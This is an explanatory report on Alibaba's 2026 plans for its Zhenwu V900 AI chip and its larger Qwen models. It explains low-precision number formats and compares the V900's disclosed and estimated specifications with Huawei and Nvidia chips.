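# Alibaba's September 2026 AI announcements: the Zhenwu V900 chip and the plan for a 5-to-10-trillion-parameter Qwen model

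## Alibaba's chips, cloud and Qwen models before the announcements

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company that runs online shopping sites, delivery services and one of the world's larger cloud-computing businesses. On 22 September 2026 it set out its plans for artificial intelligence at the Apsara Conference, the annual technology conference of its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud in Hangzhou. Most of what it presented was still to come. The main items, as they stand in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* and in the newswire copy, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), were these:

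- Zhenwu V900, an AI chip: planned, with mass production and sales from the first quarter of 2027.
- A server built around the V900, for clusters of up to 500,000 chips: unveiled, not yet on sale.
- Qwen 4, a language model: in training.
- Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, model series of 5 to 10 trillion parameters: planned, no date.
- Yitian 720 and Yitian 730, general-purpose processors: planned for 2027.
- Cloud services for AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task in many steps by using software tools: unveiled as upgrades to the existing cloud.
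- Qwen Intelligence, an agent platform for makers of mobile phones: launched.
- More than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032: a target.

Some of this changed within two months. On an earnings call on 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a model named Qwen4 Max as newly released and said V900 clusters would enter large-scale commercial use in the second quarter of 2027, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). Wu also acknowledged that the company might lower the 20-gigawatt target, according to 王's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026).

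### The company

Alibaba grew through e-commerce, which is still a larger business than its cloud. Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) gives group revenue of 269 billion yuan (about $39.6 billion) and cloud segment revenue of 48.4 billion yuan for the quarter to June 2026, the last one it had reported when the conference opened. 王 reported that cloud revenue rose to 61 billion yuan in the next quarter, 53% more than a year before, while the whole group's revenue grew 10%.

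T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, designs processors and has outside factories make them. Alibaba formed it in 2018 by buying C-Sky Microsystems, a Hangzhou designer of small embedded processors, and combining it with the chip team of its research institute, the DAMO Academy. This history comes from the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026), which also lists earlier T-Head products, including the Hanguang 800 inference chip and a controller for storage drives. In January 2026 Alibaba was preparing to spin off its chip business, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jan. 30)* (2026). But Alibaba told the Hong Kong stock exchange that during the June quarter it had combined T-Head with the cloud group in one segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services, and put its model laboratories and Qwen products in another. In November,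 Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) still described T-Head as wholly owned.

Wu, whose Chinese name is Wu Yongming, gives the main speech at Apsara. At the September 2025 conference, Wu was chief executive of the group and head of its cloud arm, and used the speech to set out a vision of artificial superintelligence, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Wu also called Alibaba Cloud "a full-stack AI service provider" (Alibaba, 2025). A full-stack company supplies every layer itself, from the chip to the finished application.

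### What an AI chip does

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. It multiplies each row by a series of large parameter tables and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

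Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, with about two operations for each parameter used to process a token. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen cores, each able to do many different things. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that do the same thing to many numbers at once, which suits this work far better.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, which start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and the software measures the error, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Inference, in which the finished model answers a user, needs only the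 forward pass, which takes about two, and leaves the parameters unchanged. A training run is a single enormous job in which thousands of chips have to stay in step, while inference is a vast number of small jobs whose total cost grows with the number of users.

Alibaba's largest model at the time of the conference, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026). It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, here about 4%. Processing one token therefore takes about 190 billion operations, rather than the 4.8 trillion it would take if every parameter were active. All the parameters must still be held in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, they fill 2,400 gigabytes. The first Zhenwu chip that Alibaba made public has 96 gigabytes of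 memory, so holding the model would take 25 chips, with no room left for the text being processed.

A model spread over 25 chips also has to pass intermediate results between them for every token. Accounts of these chips therefore usually give memory capacity and inter-chip bandwidth as well as speed. Memory capacity is how much memory sits next to the processor, usually in the form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips that the processor can read very fast. Inter-chip bandwidth is how much data per second one chip can exchange with its neighbours.

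### The Zhenwu chips up to September 2026

T-Head named its AI chips after Zhenwu, a Daoist guardian deity. China's state broadcaster showed the first one in September 2025 under the label PPU, and little else about it was public for months. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reported that T-Head published the chip's product information on 29 January 2026 under the name Zhenwu 810E, amid rumours of a stock-market listing. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM2e, an older generation of stacked memory, and exchanges data with other chips at 700 gigabytes per second over a link T-Head designed, according to TrendForce (2026).

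By then Alibaba Cloud was running the 810E in clusters of 10,000 chips and had more than 400 customers using it, including the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026). Its performance is harder to judge. Industry insiders told TechNode that it performed about as well as the H20, one of two chips that Nvidia had cut down for China to satisfy US export rules. Caixin placed the 810E's hardware between the H20 and the other, the A800, but the comparison in its digest covers memory, inter-chip bandwidth and the connection to the host computer, which don't establish how fast the chip calculates.

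The Zhenwu M890 followed on 20 May 2026. Alibaba (2026) reported 144 gigabytes of memory, 800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between chips, and three times the performance of the 810E. Memory had grown by half and inter-chip bandwidth by a seventh, so most of the threefold gain must come from faster arithmetic, but Alibaba did not define "performance". The M890 handles number formats from 32 bits down to 4. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so comparing chips in different formats can overstate the newer chip's gain.

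Seventeen M890 chips, with 144 gigabytes of memory each, could hold Qwen3.8-Max at one byte per parameter. Alibaba sells the chip in much larger groups. Its Panjiu AL128 server links 128 of them into a supernode, a group of accelerators connected so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. *Alibaba unveils new AI chip* (Cheng, 2026) gives the delay between chips as a few hundred nanoseconds. Alibaba put the server's internal bandwidth on the order of petabytes (millions of gigabytes) per second, but 128 chips at their specified 800 gigabytes per second add up to only about a tenth of a petabyte per second. Alibaba's figure may also include the traffic between each chip and its own memory.

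The M890 took up to six months to go from unveiling to commercial use at scale, which is useful context for the V900's dates. In May, Alibaba described the M890 server as already available through its model platform. In November, according to 中财网's transcript, Wu said that M890 supernodes had launched for cloud customers in August and had since reached commercial use at scale.

In May, Alibaba also promised a new Zhenwu chip every year, about Nvidia's pace, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026). It planned to release the V900 and the J900 next.

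T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of those in use served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. If that share holds for all the chips shipped, fewer than 190,000 were left for Alibaba's own work. By 20 May the total had passed 560,000, which suggests T-Head was shipping about 30,000 a month. Both totals include every chip shipped since the line began, so they mix generations and are a poor measure of computing power. The M890 made its debut only on 20 May, so nearly all of the 560,000 were presumably 810Es or earlier versions.

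Alibaba gave its customer count as "more than 400" in January, February and May. In May it specified that these were external customers in 20 industries, including China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. In September Alibaba Cloud raised the number to over 650, but did not describe the customers as external or give a new total for chips. Either business picked up sharply over the summer or the earlier figure was already out of date.

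### The Qwen models

Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models, and also the name of its chatbot app. Alibaba has released many of the models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. This has attracted users well outside China. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, switched from Meta's Llama models to Qwen, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack*.

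Alibaba calls the largest model in each Qwen generation "Max". Qwen3-Max, shown at Apsara in September 2025, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies*. Qwen3.7-Max came out on the same day as the M890 chip in May 2026, with an emphasis on completing long tasks alone. Qwen3.8-Max followed on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). In one demonstration, it worked on a programming project for 16 days without human help and submitted 265 code changes, according to 于. 于 also reported that Alibaba would release the model's weights publicly the following week, which it had not done for any earlier Max model.

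The flagship had thus grown to at most 2.4 times its earlier size in just under eleven months. The model Alibaba announced in September, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, would be two to four times the size of that flagship.

### Why Alibaba wants all three

Cost is the reason Wu gives most plainly. According to 中财网's transcript, Wu told analysts that closely integrating Alibaba's own chips and models will keep lowering the cost of each unit of computing. Part of the saving is the margin that an outside chip supplier would charge. Another part comes from designing the chips and models to fit each other. T-Head can learn which operations and number formats Qwen uses most, and Qwen's engineers can design a model for the memory they know they will have. Alibaba offered an example in May. It gave Qwen3.7-Max access to an M890, a chip absent from the model's training data, and asked it for a kernel,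 a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. After 35 hours and more than 1,000 uses of software tools, the model had produced a kernel that ran ten times as fast as the official version from T-Head, the chip's manufacturer. The result also suggests that T-Head's version left a good deal of room for improvement. The test was internal and covered only one kernel, and making one kernel ten times faster does not make a whole model ten times faster.

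Such savings matter to Alibaba because its AI laboratories and applications lost more in the September quarter than its cloud segment earned. The laboratories and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because answering the Qwen app's users had become more expensive, as 王 reported. The cloud segment's margin of 14.5% works out at about 8.8 billion yuan of profit on the same adjusted measure.

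Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has a customer in Alibaba Cloud that cannot easily stop buying from it. Several other Chinese chip designers, such as Moore Threads and Biren, have had to look for steady buyers, which Caixin's digest treats as their main weakness. T-Head could install its chips in Alibaba Cloud, find faults under real workloads and let outside customers rent the chips by the hour before anyone had to buy one.

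Supply may matter more than either. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference, according to 王. Alibaba is now trying to move training to domestic chips too. Its next Qwen model is training on T-Head chips, as Wu told analysts in November and TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reported. How new this is depends on what counts as training. TechNode had already described the 810E in January as optimised for both training and running Qwen. Geopolitechs, an enthusiastic commentary, described the chip as part of Qwen's training pipeline but treated a Qwen model trained even partly on it as a future development. These descriptions are consistent if the early work was fine-tuning or training smaller models. Wu's November remarks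 do not establish how much of the new model's training is done on domestic chips.

The usual precedent for Alibaba's strategy is Google, which designs its own AI chips, rents them out through its cloud and trains its Gemini models on them. Geopolitechs counts only Google and Alibaba as strong in all three layers. That seems too generous to Alibaba, since Baidu and Huawei also have chip units, clouds and families of models. The commentary is more convincing on the strategy's drawbacks, which it lists as heavy investment, long development cycles and concentrated risk. A cloud company that buys its chips can change supplier when one falls behind, whereas a late or slow chip from T-Head would hold back both Alibaba's cloud and its Qwen models. That objection is somewhat weaker in China, because the supplier most companies would change to is Nvidia.

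## The Zhenwu V900 chip: what was published and what was not

Alibaba has not published the V900's speed, which matters a great deal if a slow T-Head chip would hold back both Alibaba's cloud and its Qwen models. The company has published the chip's memory, its bandwidth to other chips and the number formats it handles, and says it has three times the performance of the M890. These details are enough to work out what kinds of job the chip should be good at, but not how fast it is.

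### The specification

ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) relays the short specification sheet T-Head put on its product page. The V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other chips at 1,200 gigabytes per second. Its circuits natively support number formats from 32 bits (FP32) down to 4 bits (FP4), without conversion in software. T-Head reworked the tensor core, the unit that multiplies blocks of numbers at once, to improve precision in FP8 and FP4. It also added scaling-factor formats and block sizes for MXFP8 and MXFP4, versions of FP8 and FP4 in which each block of numbers shares one scaling factor.

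The M890 already supported this range of formats natively, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026). The M890 cloud service that went on sale in August also supported MXFP4, 钟 (2026) reported in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线*. A sceptical Taiwanese review of the launch, 理財周刊's *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026), nevertheless presented FP8 and FP4 as gaps that the V900 had filled. The V900's changes are the reworked tensor core and the extra scaling options, and their value depends on how a chip calculates with so few bits.

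### How a chip calculates with four bits

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few hold an exponent that sets the number's rough size as a power of two, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 7 bits. FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

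Shorter numbers save time in two ways. At a fixed number of bytes per second, memory delivers twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones. The area of the circuit that multiplies two mantissas also shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so a designer can fit many more multipliers into the same space.

A model's parameters are mostly small fractions, and plain FP4 would round nearly all of them to 0 or 0.5. The MX formats address this by scaling the representable values to fit the numbers being stored. LongPort's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* describes the standard version, in which 32 numbers share one 8-bit scaling factor that must be a power of two. The software looks for a scale X and 32 short numbers Q so that each Q multiplied by X is close to the original number.

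Take a block of 32 parameters in which the largest, ignoring signs, is 0.70. The usual recipe finds the largest power of two that does not exceed 0.70, which is 0.5, and divides it by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. So X is 0.125. The software divides every number in the block by 0.125, rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value and stores that. Multiplying the stored value by 0.125 gives the approximation that the model will use. Eight of the 32 numbers might come out like this:

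| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | Value the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.60 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.61 | 4.88 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| −0.42 | −3.36 | −3 | −0.375 | +0.045 |
| 0.29 | 2.32 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.16 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | +0.0275 |
| −0.10 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | +0.0125 |
| −0.02 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |

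The errors are large. Two parameters that were 0.09 apart, 0.70 and 0.61, are now 0.25 apart, and −0.02 has vanished. But a model never uses one parameter alone. It adds up thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The eight originals add up to 1.27 and their replacements to 1.25. (That is a lucky block. Errors of this size with random signs would typically leave the sum off by about 0.14.)

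In return, the block's 32 four-bit numbers and 8-bit scale take up only 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number, compared with 1,024 bits for the whole block in FP32. MXFP8 needs 8.25 bits per number but is far more accurate. It would turn 0.61 into 0.625 and −0.02 into about −0.0195.

The scales add little work to the multiplication. The tensor core multiplies 32 pairs of short numbers, each pairing a parameter from one block with a data value from another, and adds the products. It then applies the two blocks' scales once to the total and adds the result to a running sum in a longer format such as FP32.

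One large number can make the rest of its block much less precise. If one of the other 24 parameters had been 6, the scale would have been 1, the four largest numbers in the table would all have become 0.5 or −0.5, and the four smallest would have become zero. In a smaller block, a large number affects fewer others, but more scales have to be stored. With 16 numbers to a block, each number takes 4.5 bits. Restricting scales to powers of two causes a different loss. If the largest number in the block had been 0.95, dividing it by 0.125 would have given 7.6, which is above the largest FP4 value, and the number would have been reduced to 0.75. A scale that can take values between the powers of two avoids this.

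T-Head's additions to the V900 target these two weaknesses, block size and scale format. They make FP4 accurate enough to replace FP8 in more models, or in more layers of one model, which then run faster. The additions do not speed up FP4 itself.

### Why training needs more precision

Training changes each parameter by a very small amount, many thousands of times. Suppose a step should lower the parameter 0.70 by 0.0001. In FP32, neighbouring values near 0.70 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the change registers. In BF16 they are about 0.004 apart, so the new value rounds back to the old one. In the MXFP4 block above, the parameter would stay at 0.75 until its unrounded value fell below 0.625, which would take 750 such steps. If the software rounds after every step, the changes never add up and the parameter stays at 0.75.

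Engineers usually deal with this by keeping a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and using a lower-precision copy for the multiplications. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the multiplications when it trained its V3 model in 2024. Even so, the error values passed backwards through the model vary in size much more than the parameters do, and small rounding errors can build up over a long training run and make it fail.

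Inference tolerates low precision better than training does because the parameters no longer change. Engineers round them once, test the rounded model against the original and keep the most sensitive layers in 8 or 16 bits. According to 赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, Alibaba describes the V900 as a chip for high-precision training and for low- and ultra-low-precision inference. A speed quoted in FP4 therefore helps a buyer judge how fast the chip runs models, but is of little use for judging how fast it trains them.

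### The claim of three times the performance

Alibaba Cloud's announcement does not state the precision at which the V900 delivers three times the performance of the M890. 赵 gives the ratio for a single chip, so it does not include any gain from connecting chips. In 中财网's transcript of the November earnings call, Eddie Wu applied the ratio to computing performance, which suggests raw arithmetic speed rather than the time a real job takes. But 钟 reported that when the M890 went on sale in the cloud, Alibaba tied that chip's threefold gain over the 810E to a particular use, training for driving systems and robots.

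The performance figure also predates the September announcement. In May, T-Head promised in its roadmap a V900 with three times the M890's performance, 216 gigabytes of memory and 1,200 gigabytes per second between chips, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. All three numbers were the same in September. Finished samples may have met all three targets exactly. Memory and link speed often match their targets because designers fix them early, but an unchanged performance ratio looks more like a design goal than a measurement.

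Without a stated precision, Alibaba could truthfully describe two chips as three times as fast as the M890 even if one trained models in FP16 at half the speed of the other. Jon Peddie, an analyst who follows the graphics-chip industry, puts the M890 at 0.6 petaFLOP/s in FP16, or 600 trillion operations per second (Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*). Suppose the M890 doubles that to 1,200 trillion in FP8 but gets no faster in FP4, as can happen when a chip accepts a format without having extra multipliers for it. A V900 that tripled the M890's speed in every format would reach 1,800 trillion in FP16 and 3,600 trillion in FP4. A V900 that reached only 900 trillion in FP16 but doubled its speed each time the number length halved would also reach 3,600 trillion in FP4, three times the M890's speed in that format.

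Whatever the precision, arithmetic has outgrown everything around it. The table takes Alibaba's two ratios at face value and sets the 810E at 1.

| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 144 | 216 |
| Inter-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 700 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Performance (810E = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Performance per unit of inter-chip bandwidth (810E = 1) | 1 | 2.6 | 5.25 |

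The V900 has 1.5 times the memory capacity and inter-chip bandwidth of the M890, and three times the performance. To avoid waiting for data from other chips, it therefore has to do twice as much arithmetic per byte received. Whether the same is true of data from its own memory is unknown, because the memory figure is for capacity, not bandwidth. If T-Head used 50% more stacks of the same memory, memory bandwidth also rose 1.5 times. Taller stacks might not have raised it at all, and a newer generation of memory could have raised it more.

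Jobs that use each parameter many times after the chip fetches it gain the most. Reading a long prompt is one, since the chip can process thousands of tokens together with the same parameters. Training is another, as long as the chips don't spend too much time exchanging results. Both could come close to the full threefold gain.

Writing the answer is different, because the model produces one token at a time for each user and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again at every step. At one byte per parameter, each byte read supports only two operations per token. If the M890 read 4 terabytes per second from memory and did 1,200 trillion FP8 operations per second (both figures are assumed for illustration), it could do 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. It would then need to run 150 users' tokens through the same parameters at once to use its full arithmetic speed.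 A V900 with three times the arithmetic speed and 1.5 times the memory bandwidth would need 300. Because Qwen3.8-Max uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token, getting 300 tokens for every parameter would take a batch of roughly 7,500.

A large cloud may well have that many requests. But the chip must also read the stored record of each user's text, which isn't shared with other users and grows with the text. AI agents accumulate long histories, so they require a lot of this reading, and running them is the business Alibaba most wants. The V900 would read these records about 1.5 times as fast as the M890 if its memory bandwidth grew in proportion to its capacity, and no faster if bandwidth stayed the same.

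Most jobs involve both calculating and moving data. If a job spent half its time on the M890 on each, and the V900 calculates three times as fast and moves data 1.5 times as fast, the whole job runs twice as fast. If calculation took 80% of the time on the M890, the job runs 2.5 times as fast, and if it took 20%, about 1.7 times. Chips can overlap some of the calculation with the movement of data, which changes these figures somewhat. For everyday inference, a speedup of 1.5 to 2.5 times seems a more sensible expectation than 3 times.

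The V900's larger memory also lets a model run on fewer chips, which reduces the data sent between them, a benefit that a speed ratio doesn't capture. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max fits on 12 V900s but needs 17 M890s. In MXFP4, it would barely fit on 6 V900s, compared with 9 M890s. Moving from MXFP8 to MXFP4 also nearly halves the data read from memory, but the M890 can use MXFP4 too. That reduction is an advantage of the V900 only where its better scaling makes FP4 usable for a model that the M890 had to run in FP8.

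### What Alibaba left out

The figure that most accounts of the launch looked for was the number of operations per second. Not even a theoretical one was available, as Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, pointed out. 理財周刊 went through the announcement and the foreign coverage and found several more gaps. Together with the price and the type of memory, the missing items are:

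- operations per second in any format, which would settle what "three times" means;
- memory bandwidth, which largely decides how fast the chip writes answers;
- the type of memory, which Alibaba calls only "GPU memory", whereas Peddie identifies the M890's as HBM3;
- power draw, where every 100 watts per chip adds 50 megawatts to a cluster of 500,000;
- the manufacturing process and the factory;
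- the price, to buy or to rent;
- results on any standard benchmark that outsiders could compare.

Some of these omissions are normal for a chip that is months from sale. Outsiders cannot test it yet, suppliers often set prices late, and power figures can change between the first samples and the final product. US export controls give Alibaba an obvious reason to keep quiet about the factory. They may also explain its silence about memory bandwidth, which would help outsiders guess the memory's generation and supplier. But Huawei published both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth for its coming Ascend 960DT, as 理財周刊 noted, so a Chinese company can evidently disclose such figures. Alibaba also does not always publish missing figures once a product is on sale. Its M890 cloud service opened in August without public prices, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*.

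The missing information matters most for Wu's claim that the V900 is the most powerful AI chip in China. This is a claim about arithmetic speed, and Alibaba gave no figure for it. Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*, concluded that the company had disclosed too little about the chip's architecture and test results for a direct comparison with Nvidia's current products. Peddie considers the number of Zhenwu chips already in use more telling than any peak figure. That number is evidence that T-Head can deliver working chips in quantity, but it counts older models and doesn't show how fast the V900 is. 赵, writing for China Science Daily, was more careful than Wu and described the V900's computing performance as leading among Chinese-designed chips, not as the highest.

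When Alibaba reported its quarterly results on 19 November, Alibaba Cloud repeated its claim that the V900 was the strongest Chinese-designed AI chip, in a statement covered by 凤凰网科技's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产* (2026). Wu repeated the threefold ratio to analysts. They added some information about timing, but did not give operations per second, memory bandwidth or any of the other missing items.

### The schedule

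In May, T-Head's roadmap listed the V900 for the third quarter of 2027 and its successor, the J900, for the third quarter of 2028, according to a table in Wccftech's *Alibaba targets Nvidia Hopper with Zhenwu M890 AI chip*. TechRadar still gave those dates in August. On 22 September Alibaba announced mass production and commercial release of the V900 for the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than the roadmap date.

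理財周刊 attributed the change to Alibaba's anxiety about China's shortage of computing power. The shortage is real, and Wu said at the conference that supply problems across the industry were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand, according to ChinaTechNews.com. But to bring the chip forward, T-Head must also have found the design further along than it had expected, secured factory capacity earlier, or left itself a generous margin in May.

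Part of the gain may also come from a change in what the date refers to. TrendForce described the May date as a launch, which could mean the start of production or when customers can use the chip in quantity. The September date is for production and first sales. In November Wu gave two dates, the first quarter of 2027 for the start of mass production and the second for large-scale commercial use of V900 supernode clusters. 王 reported the same dates. The second quarter is more relevant to the many customers who use Zhenwu chips through Alibaba's cloud. If the May date was for large-scale commercial use, the V900 has moved forward by one quarter, not two.

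The J900 is still scheduled for 2028, although Global Times wrote after the earnings call that both it and the V900 would enter mass production in 2027. In 中财网's transcript, Wu put the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028, and Yicai's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026) gives the same years. Yicai's Chinese sentence names each chip with its year and then says that both will go into mass production, so an English summary could easily have omitted the second year. A 2028 date also fits T-Head's promise of one new chip a year. The May roadmap mentioned a "breakthrough" in the J900's architecture but gave no figures for memory, bandwidth or speed.

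## How the V900 compares with Nvidia and Huawei chips

Huawei plans to have its Ascend 960DT chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter in which Alibaba plans to start producing the V900. Huawei presented the 960DT on 17 September 2026 and gave its arithmetic speed. Five days later, Eddie Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China without giving its speed.

Wu said that the V900 "currently" has the strongest computing performance of any AI chip in China, according to 量子位's *亮出“中国最强AI芯片”还不够，平头哥又甩出一手开源* (2026). Zhang's *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026) reports T-Head's narrower claim that the V900 is the most powerful Chinese AI chip in computing performance. Only Wu's claim requires the V900 to outperform the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres.

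### The published figures

"Computing performance" normally means peak arithmetic speed, the number of operations a chip can do per second if it never has to wait for data. Buyers may care more about memory, bandwidth or how fast the chip runs a real model. The table gives arithmetic speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Release | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Inter-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit speed | FP8 speed | FP4 speed |
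|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhenwu V900 | Q1 2027, planned | 216 | unpublished | 1,200 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350 card) | March 2026 | 112 | 1.4 | 2,000 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026, planned | 144 | 4 | 2,000 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027, planned | 288 | 9.6 | 2,200 | not given | 2,000 | 4,000 |
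| Huawei Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027, planned | not given | 2.4 | 2,200 | not given | not given | 8,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 96 | 4 | 900 | 148 | 296 | no FP4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 989 | 1,979 | no FP4 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 180 | 8 | 1,800 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | 2026 | 288 | 13 (early figure) | 3,600 | 7,500 (early) | 15,000 (early) | 30,000 (early) |

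The Ascend 960 speeds come from *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), and the bandwidth between those chips comes from 理財周刊. Huawei (2026) says a supernode of 4,096 chips can perform 8 million trillion FP8 operations per second. That is just under 2,000 trillion per chip, which agrees with 李's figure for the 960DT.

Most of the Ascend 950 figures come from the technical notes in *Ascend 910*, and the inter-chip bandwidth comes from Converge Digest. The Atlas 350 card uses a 28-core version of the 950PR. The full chip is faster, at 2,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, and has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to the research group Epoch AI.

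Some figures in the Nvidia rows come from third-party lists. 与非观察's *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”* (2025) gives the H20's memory and inter-chip bandwidth, and EvoKernel's *NVIDIA B200 SXM 180GB* covers the B200. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA R200 SXM (Vera Rubin)* appears to use early figures for Rubin's speed and memory bandwidth, so the final chip may well differ. The H200's speeds are half of those in *HuaWei、NVIDIA 数据中心 AI 算力对比*, which reproduces Nvidia's data sheet, because Nvidia's figures assume sparsity. This feature doubles the theoretical speed by skipping multiplications when two of every four parameters are zero, but few models have their zeros arranged that way.

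The V900 has more memory than the B200 and both Ascend 950 chips, but the 960DT has a third more than the V900. The V900's inter-chip bandwidth is 1,200 gigabytes per second, well below even the Ascend 950's 2,000. The Atlas 350 card doesn't provide the full 2,000, because its connectors carry at most 424 gigabytes per second between two cards. Nvidia's bandwidth figures count traffic in both directions, while Alibaba doesn't say how it counts. If Alibaba counted only one direction, the V900's figure would be 2,400 gigabytes per second by Nvidia's method.

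No one has published the V900's speed on a real model either. Such measurements exist for Nvidia's B200, and its total speed can vary about tenfold depending on how quickly each user receives answers. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 B200 vs MI325X*, which replays sessions of AI agents writing code, each B200 processes about 42,000 tokens per second when every user receives 96 tokens per second. The total drops to about 4,000 when every user receives 222, because the chip can serve far fewer people at once.

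### Estimating the V900's arithmetic speed

The V900's speed can be estimated only from Peddie's figure for the M890, which is 600 trillion operations per second in FP16. Mujtaba gives the same figure in *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*, but the two may have used the same material, so their agreement is little evidence that the figure is correct.

Alibaba promises that the V900 will perform three times as well as the M890, which would be 1,800 trillion operations per second in FP16. Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B200 both roughly double their speed each time the number of bits per value is halved. If the V900 does the same, it would reach about 3,600 trillion in FP8 and 7,200 trillion in FP4.

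These figures could be too high for two reasons. First, the 600 trillion may count sparsity. Mujtaba calls it comparable to the speed of Nvidia's older A100, which does 312 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 624 trillion with sparsity, and only the sparse figure is close to 600. Second, the threefold gain may hold only in FP4, and the M890 may be no faster in FP4 than in FP8. Either problem would halve the figures, and both would cut them to a quarter.

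| | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V900, if neither problem applies | 1,800 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| V900, if one applies | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| V900, if both apply | 450 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |
| Ascend 960DT | not given | 2,000 | 4,000 |

So the V900 could be 80% faster than the 960DT, 10% slower than it, or slower than even the 950DT.

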